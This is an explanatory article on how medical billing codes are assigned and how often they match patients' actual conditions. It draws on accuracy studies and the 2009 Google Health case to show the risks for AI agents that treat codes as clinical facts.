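# When AI agents treat billing codes as clinical facts

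## What a billing code records and how it is assigned

A billing code is a standard label that a hospital or doctor's office puts on a bill to identify a patient's condition or a service it provided. In the United States, the codes for conditions come from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. The edition that took effect on October 1, 2026 has 74,879 diagnosis codes, according to the *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* from the medical publisher Unbound Medicine. Hospitals use a separate set of 79,256 codes for operations and other inpatient procedures, according to *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*, a notice from ACDIS, a trade body for documentation specialists.

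The classification began in 1900 with 180 diseases, according to *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*, and Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65, began to base hospital payments on it only in 1983. Because the codes are short, standardized and available for almost every patient, health agencies now also use them to count diseases, and researchers use them to select study groups. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) lists clinical decision-making and the training of large language models among the uses of such data. All these uses treat the code as a statement about the patient, and whether it can be trusted as one depends on how it got into the record.

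### From the patient to the insurer's files

A seventy-year-old woman may come to an emergency department with a fever, a cough and a cloudy patch on her chest X-ray. The patch could be pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart. Her physician has to decide within hours whether to give antibiotics and whether to admit her, and can make both decisions sensibly without knowing which it is. Emergency clinicians described this kind of situation in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*. Some preferred the word "impression" to "diagnosis", and many said their main goal was the right treatment and the right place for the patient, with the diagnosis as a means to both.

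A diagnosis can then change as results come in. *Diagnostic consistency between admission and discharge of pediatric cases*, a study at a Chinese teaching hospital, compared the code for each child's admission diagnosis with the code for the main discharge diagnosis. It also used any provisional diagnoses from admission to help identify errors. A mismatch can be either ordinary progress from a vague diagnosis to an exact one or a mistake, and the codes alone do not show which.

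The physician writes the reasoning behind the diagnosis in a note. After the patient goes home, a certified medical coder, who never examines her, reads her chart and picks a principal diagnosis (the condition chiefly responsible for the admission). The coder then adds codes for her other conditions and for any procedures. Software uses the codes to assign the stay to a payment group, which determines what Medicare pays the hospital. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and the National Center for Health Statistics publish the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which federal law makes binding. Under these guidelines, a coder who finds the record unclear or contradictory should send the physician a query. "Urosepsis" has no default code because it can mean several things, so the coder has to ask the physician which one was meant.

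Two coders can still interpret the same note differently. In *Leveraging Electronic Health Records in International Humanitarian Clinics for Population Health Research*, two coders reviewed 8,460 visits to relief clinics in Mexico, and in nearly 23% of them one coder assigned a single code while the other assigned several. These notes were hard to code because their median length was 14 words, and a hospital chart gives a coder far more information.

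In many clinics and emergency departments, the clinician picks the code. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, reviewers checked clinicians' codes from four public hospitals in Tasmania and rated 66.8% accurate, 4.3% incorrect, and the rest somewhere in between. The reviewers agreed with one another only moderately.

The hospital next sends the insurer a claim, the bill that carries the diagnosis and procedure codes. The insurer may dispute a code before it pays, and the code may change as a result. The insurer's files then hold the codes and the dates, while the X-ray, the note and the physician's doubts stay at the hospital. How much the missing information matters depends on the question. *Assessing insurance claims as a measure for outpatient antimicrobial stewardship* compared claims from Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, with the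 medical record to see whether antibiotics suited the diagnosis, and the two sources agreed about 90% of the time. But for eight prescriptions that each treated two diagnoses, reviewers could use the record to judge each diagnosis separately and could not reliably do so from the claims.

Hospital coders finish their work after discharge, so the codes also include information that was not available earlier in the stay. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital to train models that predicted death during the stay from the final diagnosis codes alone. The best model scored 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among its strongest predictors were the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which could not have been available in time to help the patient.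 The hospital database stored no times for its codes, and its documentation warns against using them this way. Even so, of 92 published models that used this database or its predecessor to predict events within a stay, 37 used codes from the same stay as inputs.

### Claim, visit and problem list

One record system can hold the same code in three places, and it means something different in each.

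A diagnosis code on a claim gives the reason for the billed services. For a hospital stay, the coding guidelines limit additional diagnoses to conditions that needed evaluation, treatment, tests, more nursing or a longer stay, so coders correctly leave out conditions that played no part in the stay.

A visit diagnosis, which many systems call an "encounter diagnosis", is what the clinician attached to one appointment. *A longitudinal footprint of genetic epilepsies using automated electronic medical record interpretation* describes how clinicians at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia choose from ordinary clinical terms such as "absence seizure", and the system maps each term to an ICD code. Visit diagnoses often go into the claim, but they can be narrower or looser than the patient's actual condition. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*,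 a guide for people who build prediction models, notes that an emergency patient's codes may cover only the complaint that brought the patient in, and that a code can stand for a possibility the doctor considered before reaching the final diagnosis.

The problem list is where clinicians record a patient's conditions for use in care. It comes closest to a clinical statement about the patient, provided someone maintains it. *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care* (Nair, Bekker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 studies, 59 of which reported lists that were incomplete, outdated or duplicated, or that clinicians bypassed in favor of free text. The causes were mostly organizational. Clinics had not decided who was responsible for the list when several clinicians shared a patient, and physicians disagreed about what counts as a problem.

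A condition can also go uncoded. *Strabismus and Strabismus Surgery in the U.S. Veterans Health Administration* gives the example of a patient whose eyes become misaligned during a stroke. The note may mention the misalignment while the problem list omits it and the visit code names only double vision. Physicians in the veterans' system do not need the codes for reimbursement, so they have less reason to enter them carefully.

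A billing code looks the same in a database no matter who entered it or why. J18.9, pneumonia of unspecified cause, may be there because a coder put it on a claim, a doctor attached it to a visit to request an X-ray, or a nurse carried it over on a problem list from two winters ago.

### The rules that separate codes from facts

Suppose the hospital admits the woman, treats her for four days, and discharges her with a summary that reads "probable pneumonia". For hospital inpatients, the guidelines direct the coder to "code the condition as if it existed or was established". The same rule applies to "suspected", "likely", "possible" and "still to be ruled out". CMS and NCHS explain that the tests, observation and first treatment correspond closely to those for the established disease. This is a sensible rule for paying hospitals, since the hospital did the work of treating pneumonia whether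 or not she had it.

Now suppose the emergency physician had sent her home with the same two words in the note. The outpatient rule forbids coding a "probable" or "suspected" diagnosis, so the coder records the fever, the cough and the abnormal X-ray instead. Her condition and her physician's uncertainty are the same in both versions, but the coder records pneumonia only in the one where she is admitted.

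The claim has no field for marking a diagnosis as "probable". Inpatient claims include a present-on-admission indicator for each diagnosis, but it records only the timing of the condition, not how certain the diagnosis is. A pneumonia documented as "probable" at discharge gets a Y, for yes, if the signs that led to the diagnosis were present when the patient arrived.

Other coding rules can also add diagnoses that no clinician confirmed. If an inpatient's physician writes that the cause is either one disease or another, the coder codes both as if they were confirmed. When only one can be true, the coded record will contain a false diagnosis. A "borderline" condition is also coded as confirmed, for inpatients and outpatients, unless the classification has a separate entry for the borderline state. Where the classification links two conditions with the word "with", the coder must treat them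 as related even if no clinician wrote that they were. For example, a patient with diabetes and chronic kidney disease gets a code for diabetic kidney disease unless the record clearly states that the two are unrelated.

The broadest of these rules is that a code is based on the provider's statement that the patient has the condition, not on the clinical criteria behind the diagnosis. The guidelines call that statement sufficient. If a physician writes "diabetes", the coder codes diabetes, whatever the blood sugar results. This protects patients and doctors by keeping coders from second-guessing diagnoses, and it means that a code records what a clinician wrote. Even the stricter rules for HIV, Zika and COVID-19 work this way. They override the inpatient rule and allow codes for confirmed cases only, but the provider's statement is enough to confirm a case, even without a test result in the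 record.

The same principle can leave conditions uncoded. Coders cannot code an inpatient's abnormal laboratory result unless the provider indicates that it is clinically significant. A dietitian's note can support a code for body mass index, but the patient's provider has to document the diagnosis of obesity. A code may therefore be missing only because no provider documented the diagnosis.

### Coarse categories and codes that stay

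A correctly assigned code can still be broader than the patient's condition. ICD-10-CM has "other" codes for conditions that the record describes in detail but the classification does not list, and "unspecified" codes for records with too little detail. J18.9, the code for pneumonia with an unspecified organism, covers both patients whose tests found no organism and patients whose physician did not write the organism down.

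Until October 2026, a single code covered every adult with a body mass index of 19.9 or less, so a dangerously thin patient with an index of 14 got the same code as a healthy one at 19.5. Norwood's *New 2027 ICD-10 codes are out (effective Oct. 1)* reports that two codes replace it, one for an index of 18.4 or less and another for 18.5 to 19.9. Older records keep the single code.

Codes also remain on record after the conditions they name have resolved. Coders should leave a resolved condition off later bills, though they may use a "history of" code if it still affects care. Earlier bills don't change. If a heart scan three weeks later shows that the woman's patch was fluid and that she never had pneumonia, the pneumonia code remains in the insurer's files, because the hospital coded the stay as the rules required and has no coding error to correct.

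Outdated codes can also remain in a patient's record after a disease progresses. *A software package for efficient patient trajectory analysis*, which traced bladder cancer through ICD-10 codes, found patients on therapy for advanced cancer whose records still had an early-stage code.

Problem lists accumulate entries in the same way. One study in the review by Nair and colleagues followed 517 pediatric trauma encounters and found that staff mostly added items, seldom marked them as resolved and rarely deleted them. Another study, of 892,329 US primary care patients, found diagnoses still listed far beyond their expected duration. Several studies also found that marking a list as reviewed did not reliably go with any meaningful update.

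Financial incentives also distort codes, because some insurers earn more for members with certain diagnoses and some pay for a test only when the claim carries certain codes. But every discrepancy described so far would occur even if the physician and coder were careful and honest and had nothing to gain.

### Two measures of error

Researchers measure a code's accuracy by comparing it with a reference, most often chart review, in which a trained person reads the full record and decides whether the patient had the condition. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who have the code. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients with the code who have the condition. Calculating one from the other also requires specificity, the share of patients without the condition who lack the code.

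Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and that its code has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the record | 140 | 98 | 238 |
| No code in the record | 60 | 9,702 | 9,762 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 200 patients with the disease, 70% have the code, which is 140 people, and 60 do not. The code is also assigned to 1% of the 9,800 people without the disease, which is 98 people. Of the 238 people with the code, 140 have the disease, so the PPV is 140 / 238, or 59%. About two in five of the codes are false despite the 99% specificity, because far more people are without the disease than with it.

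In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 2%. Raise it to 20%, as on a specialist ward, and the PPV of the same code climbs to 95%. Lower it to 0.2%, as in a general screening population, and the PPV falls to 12%. A PPV from one hospital's specialist patients therefore cannot simply carry over to an insurer's whole membership.

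Studies report PPV more often than sensitivity. Of the 280 studies that Campbell and colleagues reviewed, 250 reported PPV and 195 reported sensitivity. This is probably because PPV takes less work to estimate. A researcher can estimate it by pulling the charts of patients who have the code, whereas estimating sensitivity requires finding the patients who have the disease but not the code.

PPV and sensitivity can differ widely. *Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity* compared the problem lists of emergency patients with heart failure against chart review. For the ten most common conditions, PPV ranged from 88.1% to 100%, while sensitivity ranged from 28.6% (for obesity) to 80.8%. An entry for one of these conditions was usually correct, but the absence of obesity from a list was weak evidence that the patient was not obese.

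### What changes when an agent reads the code

People who work with medical records learn to discount codes. In a comment on Halamka's *The Limitations of Administrative Data* (2009), a hospital technology chief's blog post about billing data, the physician David McCallie wrote that he rarely paid attention to coded data and looked for notes by doctors he trusted. A nurse who sees "pneumonia" in the woman's history can ask her about it, open the discharge summary, or recall that hospital coders record a "probable" diagnosis as a definite one. An automated step that reads only the diagnosis field gets a code and a date, without the word "probable", and the next step uses them unless a designer has built in a check. An agent is an AI system that reads data through software tools and takes actions such as ordering a test, messaging a patient, or approving or denying a payment. An agent with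 access to the notes could check them too, but only if its instructions or training prompt it to. Campbell and colleagues warn that biases from inaccurate codes are hard to detect and correct once they are part of automated processes. In the worked example, a clinician would see the 98 patients with a false code one at a time and could question the code each time. An agent told to message everyone with the code would write to all 98 about a disease they do not have, and to none of the 60 who have the disease without the code.

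## How often codes match the patient's condition

The 59% PPV in the worked example came from invented figures, but a quarter of published results for real codes are no better. The broadest evidence is a 2026 review by Campbell and colleagues of studies that compared diagnosis codes with a second source of information about the same patients. In April 2025 they searched three databases of medical papers and found 9,767 records, of which they read 883 in full and kept 280.

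To measure codes on their own, the review excluded rules that combine codes from different disease chapters. It also excluded symptom codes and studies of patients selected for already having another illness. Its figures therefore apply to an automated step that finds one code in a diagnosis field and has no other information.

The second source was the patient's chart in 150 of the studies, another administrative database in 31, laboratory tests in 27, a disease registry in 20 and the patients' own survey answers in 9. The studies differed too much to pool, so Campbell and colleagues gave the range of the middle half of the results, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters.

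| Measure | Middle half of results |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44.0–91.4% |
| Specificity | 90.0–99.6% |
| PPV | 59.4–91.1% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of patients without the code who lack the condition | 90.0–99.5% |

They conclude that codes have "moderate to high accuracy" for true positives and "high to very high accuracy" for true negatives.

### From a range to one patient

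That conclusion is suitable for counting patients, because false codes and missing codes partly cancel out in a total, but they don't cancel out in a decision about one person. Within the middle half, the share of coded patients who do not have the condition ranges from about one in eleven to two in five.

How high the PPV has to be depends on what the agent does next. Suppose that an action brings a benefit B to a patient who has the condition and a harm H to a patient who does not. Acting on the code alone does more good than harm, on average, only if

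PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × H, or equivalently PPV > H / (B + H).

If acting on a wrong code does as much harm as acting on a correct one does good, the positive predictive value (PPV) has to exceed 50%. If the harm is three times as large as the benefit, the PPV has to exceed 75%, and if it is nineteen times as large, 95%. Inviting someone wrongly coded as diabetic to a free eye check does almost no harm, so a PPV of 60% is enough to justify the invitation. A blood thinner given for a clot the patient doesn't have can cause serious bleeding, so even a code with a PPV at the top of the middle half may not be accurate enough.

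Researchers usually accept some errors when they call a code "valid". *Validated Administrative Data-Based ICD-10 Algorithms for Chronic Conditions* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counted a rule as highly valid if its sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) were both at least 70%, and found such rules for more than 40 conditions. A rule with a PPV of 70% is wrong about three in ten of the patients it selects. Epidemiologists can often accept that because the error rate is known and their analysis can allow for it.

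The high negative predictive values (NPVs) in these studies may owe more to the rarity of the conditions than to the coding. Most of the conditions are uncommon among the patients examined, and if 2% of patients have a disease, a code that nobody ever assigned would have an NPV of 98%.

### Seventeen conditions in Alberta

Accuracy varies widely by type of disease. In the review by Campbell and colleagues, the middle half of the sensitivities ran from 70.4% to 99.9% for cancers, from 29.0% to 82.5% for infectious diseases, and from 18.4% to 93.6% for hormonal, nutritional and metabolic diseases, though only seven studies covered that last group.

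Comparisons across studies mix differences between diseases with differences between hospitals and methods. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Validity of ICD-10 Administrative Data in Coding Comorbidities*, avoided much of this problem by studying only patients in Alberta, Canada. They used three groups of adult hospital patients: 4,008 from 2003, 3,045 from 2015 and 9,024 discharged between 2017 and mid-2022 (the "2022 cohort"). Trained nurses read the charts, including discharge summaries, consultation reports and daily progress notes, and noted which of 17 conditions each patient had. The researchers compared the nurses' findings with the codes hospital coders had assigned to the same stays.

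These are seven of the 17 conditions in the 2022 cohort, from the supplement to Pan and colleagues' study. The last column is 100% minus the NPV.

| Condition | Have it, by chart | Have the code | Sensitivity | PPV | Have it despite no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 18.9% | 17.8% | 89.7% | 95.1% | 2.4% |
| Metastatic cancer | 5.6% | 5.2% | 74.8% | 80.6% | 1.5% |
| Heart failure | 9.7% | 6.1% | 52.8% | 83.7% | 4.9% |
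| Hypertension | 44.4% | 14.5% | 29.5% | 90.5% | 36.6% |
| Depression | 10.6% | 0.9% | 5.9% | 71.8% | 10.0% |
| Peptic ulcer disease | 19.1% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 46.8% | 18.7% |
| Paralysis | 0.4% | 0.7% | 12.5% | 6.7% | 0.3% |

Diabetes codes match patients' conditions well because Canadian coders must record diabetes whenever the chart documents it. They record most other conditions only if these meet further criteria, such as prolonging the stay. Most patients with hypertension have no code for it, and in many of these cases the coder made no mistake.

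The paralysis code had a specificity of 99.4%, but many of the codes were false because paralysis is so rare, as in the worked example. The percentages imply that about 60 patients had the code and about four of them were paralyzed according to their charts. An agent that arranged wheelchair transport for everyone with this code would be wrong for about 14 of every 15 patients.

Sensitivity was also lower in the 2022 cohort than in 2003 for 16 of the 17 conditions, all except diabetes. Pan and colleagues attribute this mainly to growing patient numbers and the limited time coders have for each chart, which now also holds more documents, but they did not test that explanation.

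The codes were still useful for predicting deaths in the hospital. In the 2022 cohort, a model that used only the 17 coded conditions scored 0.78 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing), close to the score of a model that used the nurses' findings. A hospital could reasonably use these codes to compare death rates between groups of patients, but not to decide whether a particular patient has depression.

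### Sweden, Japan and diseases of the skin

Swedish codes look more accurate. Everhov, Frisell and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy in the Swedish national patient register*, reviewed 89 studies of a national database that covers hospital stays and specialist outpatient visits. When diagnoses were checked against patients' charts, the median PPV was 84%, and the middle half of values ran from 72% to 93%. Having a single health system with national coverage probably helps, as does leaving out primary care, where doctors deal with many vague complaints. But without primary care, the register is of little use for hypertension, depression or type 2 diabetes.

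Codes for specific diseases are less reliable than codes for broader categories. In Sweden, a code for any inflammatory bowel disease had a PPV of 93%, but a code for Crohn's disease, one form of it, had a PPV of 72%, mostly because doctors had confused Crohn's with ulcerative colitis, another form. The PPV was 96% for any dementia and 64% for Alzheimer's disease. An agent that relies on a code for a specific disease would often be right about the kind of illness but wrong about the disease, which matters if the patient's actual disease needs a different drug.

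*Validity of diagnoses, procedures, and birth records* (Maki, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2025) checked the insurance data of patients under 16 at a Tokyo teaching hospital. All 53 children coded with Down syndrome had it, but only 7 of 10 coded with bleeding inside the skull without an injury did. The researchers suspect that some of the bleeding codes were left over from bleeds that had already resolved. Down syndrome is lifelong, so its code cannot go out of date in this way.

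How accurately billing codes identify a skin disease depends on whether anyone has developed a good rule for using them. ReachMD's *Wide Variability in Dermatology ICD Code Validity* (2026) summarizes a *JAMA Dermatology* review of 59 US studies. The most accurate rules often had PPVs of 90% or more, but they combined several codes or added a prescription, a procedure or a dermatologist's documentation. The reviewers found no validated rule for rosacea or seborrheic dermatitis, both common conditions, so an agent that reads a rosacea code has no published error rate to use.

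### Procedure codes

Codes for operations are more reliable than codes for diseases. In the review by Everhov and colleagues, the median PPV was 97% for surgical procedures and 84% for diagnoses. It was 99% for stoma reversals and 97% for obesity surgery. This makes sense because an operation either happened or did not, and it leaves a report, whereas a diagnosis is a judgment that another doctor might not share.

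The advantage is smaller for care outside the operating room. In one Swedish study of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, the national register's codes for giving biologic drugs, which are injected or infused, captured 9.3% of these treatments.

Payment rules can also leave undisputed care out of the codes. Japan's insurance system lets a hospital record only one kind of breathing support per day. A newborn who gets a ventilator in the morning and high-flow oxygen through the nose in the evening will usually have a code for the ventilator alone, because it pays more. Maki and colleagues found a code for high-flow oxygen on only half of the days when newborns in intensive care received it, and on 36% of the days when older children in intensive care did.

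The ventilator code is seldom false (its PPV was 98% for newborns), but it covers more than one kind of breathing support. It applies to ventilation through a tube in the windpipe and, under certain conditions, to milder support through a mask or the nose. Software that took the code to mean "this child had a tube in the windpipe" would therefore often be wrong.

### Missing codes

In Alberta, 10.6% of all patients had depression according to their charts, as did 10.0% of patients without a depression code, so a missing code was almost no evidence that a patient didn't have depression. For hypertension, the share was 44.4% among all patients and 36.6% among those without the code. Diabetes was the only common condition in the table that was much less likely when the code was missing, with the chance falling from 18.9% to 2.4%.

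Including codes from earlier hospital stays can identify more patients who have a condition, but it can also lower the PPV. When Pan and colleagues added codes from the five previous years, the sensitivity of the hypertension codes rose from 29.5% to 66.3%, and their PPV fell from 90.5% to 86.9%. For cancer, adding just one previous year lowered the PPV from 89.2% to 45.1%. The researchers do not explain that drop, but tumors that surgeons had removed before the later stay may account for part of it.

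Chronic kidney disease allows a cleaner comparison between codes and patients' conditions, because blood tests can reveal it without anyone reading a chart. The test estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood, and two low results at least 90 days apart point to the disease. *A retrospective multi-site examination of chronic kidney disease using longitudinal laboratory results* checked whether patients whose tests showed moderate to severe disease had the matching code. The share without one varied widely among three US health care organizations, at 78%, 32% and 66%.

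Codes are often missing elsewhere too. *The Underdiagnosis of Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that 53.1% of patients with the disease in Germany had no code for it, and that women were less likely than men to have one. *First-time diagnosis and referral practices for individuals with CKD* reports that 98.4% of patients in Japanese clinics had no code three months after meeting the criteria, and 96.9% still had none after a year. The studies used different definitions and patient groups, so their figures can't be used to rank the countries.

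Codes for infections can be missing too. At a Berlin children's hospital, 38.8% of the children who tested positive for flu in the laboratory had a flu code, according to *Characteristics of influenza, SARS-CoV-2, and RSV surveillance systems that utilise ICD-coded data*. Of the children who tested negative, 98.0% had no flu code. A doctor treating a feverish child for a viral infection has little reason to name the virus on the bill.

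An agent that treats a missing code as a sign of health will err toward doing too little. It will leave people out of a recall list, skip a follow-up test, or approve a normal dose of a drug that failing kidneys cannot clear. These errors may go unnoticed, because patients who should have been contacted don't know it.

*Differences in chronic kidney disease management based on identification and diagnosis* found that 61% of 20,488 people in a Swedish region who met the criteria for chronic kidney disease had no diagnosis code for it or for a related condition. Of those without a code, 21% had the recommended urine test, compared with 50% of those with one. An English study, *Uncoded chronic kidney disease prevalence in secondary care* (Dolan, Anand and colleagues, 2025), cites evidence that coded patients are better managed and less likely to die.

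In the Swedish data, patients with a code were more likely to be hospitalized, even after adjustment. The likeliest explanation is that sicker patients get codes and doctors look after coded patients more closely, so the data don't show that the code itself protects people. If an agent uses codes to choose whom to test, people without a code will remain untested and therefore uncoded.

Uneven gaps in coding can reverse the apparent link between a condition and its outcome. In *Risk scores built on diagnosis codes alone stopped predicting death* (2026), David Talby, whose company sells software that extracts diagnoses from clinical notes, describes a Finnish study that used a language model to search the notes of 102,525 patients aged 50 to 80 for signs of frailty. Patients with incontinence in their notes died at twice the rate of other patients, but those with a code for incontinence died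 at 0.65 times the rate of others. A program that used the code to find frail people would have ranked some of the frailest last.

That seems to conflict with the Alberta result, where poor coding made predictions of death only slightly worse, but both can be right. Deaths during a hospital stay depend heavily on severe illness, which coders tend to record because it takes up the hospital's time. Deaths over many years depend more on slow decline, much of which nurses and home care workers write down but nobody codes.

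*Variation in multimorbidity estimates due to clinical coding* (2026), a study of 7.2 million adults in England, found that estimates of how many people have several long-term conditions depend strongly on which coding system researchers use. The estimates differed most for younger adults and ethnic minority groups.

### How far to trust the chart

All of these figures depend on what researchers compared the codes with, usually a chart. A chart contains only what someone looked for and wrote down. If no one tested a patient's kidneys, any kidney disease will be missing from both the chart and the codes, and researchers will count the missing code as correct. Chart review can therefore make codes look more complete than they are.

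A code's PPV depends on how strictly reviewers define the disease. In a Swedish study, the PPV of the heart failure code was 62% when researchers accepted only cases that met strict criteria, and 94% when they also accepted probable cases. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease common in smokers, the figures were 21.7% and 93%. The strict figure suits someone planning a drug trial, who needs patients with proven disease, while the broader one suits someone planning a vaccination campaign, who can include probable cases.

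The peptic ulcer row is the oddest in the Alberta table, and definitions may explain it too. A rate of 19.1% among hospital patients is high, and the nurses may have counted old ulcers or related complaints that a coder would ignore. The definitions of peptic ulcer and depression also changed slightly between the 2015 and 2022 cohorts, so their trends are less reliable than the others.

Careful reviewers also disagree with each other. In Tokyo, two pediatricians read the same charts separately, and Maki and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 1.00 for Down syndrome but 0.36 for blood cancer, because the two had different views on whether a child in remission still has the disease. After discussion they decided that such a child does, and the PPV was 96%. The other choice would have given a lower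 PPV for the same codes and children.

Reviewers also overlook things. Yesil Science's *Hospital coding misses half of addiction cases* (2026) describes a study of 2,256 patients at a British emergency department. A panel made the final judgment that 12.1% of the visits involved alcohol, drugs or self-harm. The codes recorded these in 6.0% of visits, and clinicians who reviewed the records flagged 10.0%. A language model flagged 15.6%, so it probably raised some false alarms, but it was considerably more accurate than the clinicians on drug-related visits. In many of the studies that Campbell and colleagues collected, the standard was probably a review like the one those clinicians did. Campbell and colleagues rated the standard as having a high risk of bias in 125 of the 280.

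### Who was studied, and when

The choice of patients can affect a PPV as much as the quality of the coding does. An earlier review of the Swedish register found PPVs of 85–95%, higher than the newer review found. Everhov and colleagues suspect this is because many of the older studies looked only at the main diagnosis of a hospital stay. Secondary diagnoses, which make up most of the codes in a long record, get less scrutiny. Many samples are also very small. One Swedish PPV of 100% is based on seven patients, and the Tokyo PPV of 70% for bleeding in the skull is based on ten, with a plausible range of 40% to 89%.

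Everhov and colleagues suggest that researchers may seldom validate codes they expect to be inaccurate, and may not publish the result when a code does prove inaccurate. If so, the published figures are too favorable, and unstudied codes are probably less accurate than the ones in the tables.

Nearly all the evidence comes from rich countries. Of the 280 studies in the review by Campbell and colleagues, 72.1% were done in the United States, Canada or Australia, one in Malaysia and one in Thailand. Accuracy figures also depend on local payment rules, as the Japanese oxygen code shows, so an American PPV is a weak guide for a hospital in Nairobi and isn't safe to rely on in Tokyo either.

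The evidence is also aging. The number of new validation studies has declined since 2021, and 116 of the 280 tested only codes from ICD-9, the previous edition of the classification. Charts have become harder to access because of privacy rules and the cost of having people read them. Coding practices keep changing too. In Alberta, 80.0% of patients with kidney disease had the code in 2003 and 14.6% had it in the 2022 cohort, while the PPV rose from 63.7% to 96.3%. An agent set up with the 2003 figures would distrust a code that is now nearly always right and rely on the code's absence, which now means very little.

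## How Google Health showed billing codes as a patient's illnesses in 2009

In March 2009 Dave deBronkart, who had recovered from kidney cancer, copied his hospital records into Google Health, a free service where patients could collect records from different doctors. The service listed an aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) and cancer that had spread to his brain or spinal cord, neither of which he had ever had. He published the whole list, and Google and the hospital publicly explained what they had done, so readers can trace how billing codes came to be shown as his illnesses.

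### The transfer

deBronkart learned in January 2007 that he had advanced kidney cancer. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston he had surgery and four weeks of interleukin-2, a drug that stirs the immune system against the tumor, and by 2009 he was well. He told the story of the transfer in a blog post on April 1, 2009, and attached it that June to his *Testimony before the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics* (2009), a body that advises the US government on health data.

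He opened PatientSite, the hospital's patient portal, ticked every box and clicked "Upload". Google Health then displayed an alarm that called for immediate attention. He was taking hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug that can lower potassium, and according to his new record his potassium was already low. It had been low during a hospital stay two years earlier, but not since.

The service also showed 33 conditions. Only three had dates, and the date for deBronkart's cancer was four months too late. These are some of the entries, with his account of each.

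| Entry in Google Health | What was true |
|---|---|
| Aortic aneurysm | He never had one |
| Spread of cancer to brain or spinal cord | It never happened |
| Low potassium | True two years earlier, in the hospital |
| Anxiety disorder | He received medicine for anxiety while cancer treatment was making him vomit |
| Migraine headache | He had had optical migraines, a dazzling pattern in his vision, without pain |

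The migraine label seems to have misled a doctor before it reached Google. During the patient's cancer workup, a resident assumed that he had headaches, and the patient explained that he didn't. Google Health linked the entry to a general article about migraines without checking with him.

The omissions were more dangerous than the false entries. PatientSite let him transfer only diagnoses, medications and allergies, so his laboratory results, weight and blood pressure were left out. The medication data included his current blood pressure drug but not the interleukin-2. The allergy data omitted the instruction that mattered most to him, never to take steroids, which could undo the immune treatment that had saved his life. He had written "no steroids" on hospital forms at many visits. If a new doctor had relied on Google Health and prescribed cortisone, the software would have had no steroid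 warning to check the prescription against.

### How he found the cause

At first deBronkart wondered why his doctor had never told him about these illnesses, he recalled in *Evolution 4* (2017), a retrospective on his blog. When he realized that some of them were wrong, he contacted the hospital's technical support, where someone told him that 5,000 other people had used the feature and nobody had complained. Gilles Frydman, who had founded a network of online cancer communities, questioned that number in a comment on Halamka's *The Limitations of Administrative Data*. He pointed out that the hospital had initially offered the transfer to 5,000 patients, and he asked how many had gone through with it.

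Doctors whom deBronkart knew through the blog e-patients.net quickly guessed that the hospital had sent Google the codes from his insurance bills, labeled as diagnoses, and he confirmed it. The *Boston Globe* put the story on its front page on April 13.

John Halamka, the hospital's chief information officer, replied the same day. He wrote that the problem had nothing to do with Google or any other company storing patients' records. He said billing data was imprecise but gave a starting point, and that Blue Cross of Massachusetts and a few Medicare pilot programs were also sending it to Google Health. deBronkart answered that it was worse than nothing, because he had to check every item himself. Two days later they discussed the data by phone with deBronkart's physician, Danny Sands, and Google's product manager, Roni Zeiger. By the end of that week Halamka had changed his mind. In *Lessons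 Learned from e-Patient Dave* (2009) he called it a mistake to share billing data as clinical history.

On April 27, Zeiger wrote on Google's blog that a bill can carry a false diagnosis in two ways (Google, 2009). Sometimes no code fits the patient, and the doctor or an administrator picks one that is "close enough". At other times the code names a disease the doctor is trying to rule out, and it stays on the record after the tests come back clear. Today's coding rules allow the second practice only for hospital inpatients. Neither Zeiger nor Halamka said in these posts which of the two had put an aneurysm on deBronkart's record.

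Both organizations had known that billing data had limits but used it anyway, partly because software could read it. Google's educational articles were tied to billing codes, so Halamka expected patients to lose features if the hospital sent the doctors' own wording instead.

The hospital made that trade anyway about two and a half weeks after deBronkart's post, when it stopped sending codes from its billing systems and filled the "Conditions" page from the problem list instead. It also planned to rename the upload box from "Diagnoses" to "Problem List". To restore the lost features, Halamka asked the National Library of Medicine to match the hospital's problem-list terms to SNOMED CT, a coding vocabulary built for clinical use. By May 13 the library had matched 93% of them, according to the Society for Participatory Medicine (2009).

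### A false alarm from a correct code

The potassium alarm is more instructive than the aneurysm because the billing code behind it was correct. deBronkart had low potassium in the hospital, and the hospital put it on the bill. The export program sent the code as a diagnosis without a date. Google Health listed it under "Conditions" and, with no date, treated it as current. The drug checker then compared his conditions with his medications and found a combination that doctors do worry about. Every program worked as its designers intended, but together they produced a warning about a problem that had ended two years earlier.

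On the bill, the code meant that the hospital had dealt with low potassium during one stay, but Google's page showed the same code as a condition the patient had now. deBronkart wrote that nobody in the business counted on the billing data to be meaningful, but Google did not treat the data with the same doubt.

Bills carry dates, and including them would have prevented the alarm. Dates would have helped little with the aneurysm entry, since an aneurysm coded in 2007 would still have seemed relevant to a doctor in 2009. To discount that entry, Google Health needed data showing that it came from a bill and, preferably, whether any doctor had confirmed it.

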